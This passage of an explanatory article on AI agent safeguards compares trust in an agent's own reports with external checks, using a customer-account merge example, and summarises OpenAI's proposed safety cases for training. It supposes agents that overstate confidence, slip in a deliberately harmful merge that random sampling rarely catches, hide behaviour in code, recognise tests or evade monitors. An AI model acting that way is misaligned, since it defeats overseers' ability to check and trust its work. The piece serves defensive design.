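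These costs can change the result of the break-even calculation. With a 1% chance of the strategic incident, the stronger limit reduces expected losses by $200,000 a year more than the cooperative measure does. If the agent's work is worth $3 million a year and the limit prevents 8.6% of it, the company loses $258,000 a year in work and would do better with the cooperative measure, provided that measure costs little. At a 5% chance, the limit's advantage is $1.8 million a year, far more than the value of the lost work. Cooperative measures have costs too, because an agent that asks more questions takes up more of people's time.

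Many limits barely slow an agent's work, though. The PocketOS token was needed only for changing web domains, and removing its power to delete volumes would not have slowed that work. So a company should first take away access that the job never uses, then require approval for irreversible actions, which are rare. Tracking every piece of information is worth considering where an agent reads material from strangers and can also do serious damage. Mallen also suggests dividing a large project into small tasks for separate agents, so that each has less to gain from breaking the rules. He expects the agents to coordinate less well as a result, much as people do in a bureaucracy.

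### Replacing an agent's word with outside checks

A company can often turn a cooperative safeguard into an external one by getting the same information or decision from a source other than the agent. Suppose an online retailer asks a coding agent with database access to merge the many duplicates among its 200,000 customer accounts. The retailer tells the agent to ask before making risky changes, state how confident it is, and report what it did.

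The retailer can replace the instruction to ask with a fixed approval gate by giving the agent a credential that can read the accounts but not change them. The agent submits a list of 4,000 proposed merges, and the software holds every merge for a manager's approval, whether or not the agent considers it risky. The manager sees each account's name, address and latest order, taken directly from the database.

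The agent says it is 99.9% sure of each match, which would mean about four mistakes in the whole list. The retailer can replace that figure with an outside estimate by drawing 200 of the merges at random after the agent submits the list and having staff compare the accounts. If they find three mistakes, the best estimate for the full list is 60, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to about 170. The manager then knows that the agent was badly overconfident and can send the list back.

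After the agent has corrected the list and a new sample looks good, the retailer runs the merge on a copy of the database. A test that the agent can't read or edit then replaces its completion report. The test checks that every order still belongs to an account, that customers' total store credit is the same as before, and that the number of accounts has fallen by exactly the number of approved merges. The database keeps its own record of the changes, in storage that the agent can't alter. Some things still depend on the agent's honesty:

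- It may have noticed a problem that no test covers. For example, a father and son with the same name may live at the same address, and the agent may know that its method can't tell them apart.
- It may have included one harmful merge on purpose, such as one that gives a stranger access to a particular customer's account. A random sample of 200 from 4,000 has only a 5% chance of including it.
- It may know of a safer way to do the job, such as linking the duplicate accounts without merging them.
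- If it also wrote the program that performs the merge, that program may do something else as well.

The retailer can remove the last problem by having its own engineers write the merge program and accepting only pairs of account numbers from the agent. It can reduce the second by having staff check every merge that involves a valuable account. It can't do much about the first and third, because it doesn't know what to look for. Effort spent on the agent's cooperation is worth most for those two problems. The company should encourage the agent to raise doubts about things nobody has thought to check, rather than train or instruct it to repeat what the database already records.

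### How OpenAI's safety cases combine the two

A developer that combines many safeguards needs a way to decide whether together they are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because unexpected behaviour can emerge at each new level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

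The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposal's three technical parts. OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defence. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and adjust their graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should also measure how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which a training run must stop. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to write reasoning that evades monitoring.

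The second part is containment. Developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, and close any gaps they find. The third is monitoring, with live alerts that can pause a run before it does harm. OpenAI also recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so investigators don't have to rely on a record that somebody could have edited.

The published guidelines don't specify how much effort each part should get. Calling alignment training the first line of defence describes its place in the sequence, but doesn't imply that a good alignment score can make up for a weak sandbox. The evidence for the three parts also differs in quality. A developer can attack a sandbox and see whether it holds, but an alignment score may be partly due to the model recognising the test. In a sensible safety case, the developer would therefore assess whether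 the run would still be acceptably safe if the alignment results were wrong.

Some of the rules also account for people being unreliable. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Several senior leaders should review the safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't settle how to protect a model's users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, prioritizes sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin using a model. For public release, it adds protection against misuse. This shift makes sense because a model in training can do much of its work in isolation, but a customer's agent needs access to real systems.

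OpenAI has since proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the requirements for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model, which OpenAI has found harder as models improve. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the figures it has published for its own models.

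thezvi thinks the September guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that they would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would most like OpenAI to count an attempted violation as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model called it off for strategic reasons. This would make external limits more useful, because a blocked attempt does no harm but may reveal what the agent was trying to do. If the retailer's agent tried to change an account directly, for example, the database would refuse, and the retailer would have a reason to check the rest of its work more closely.
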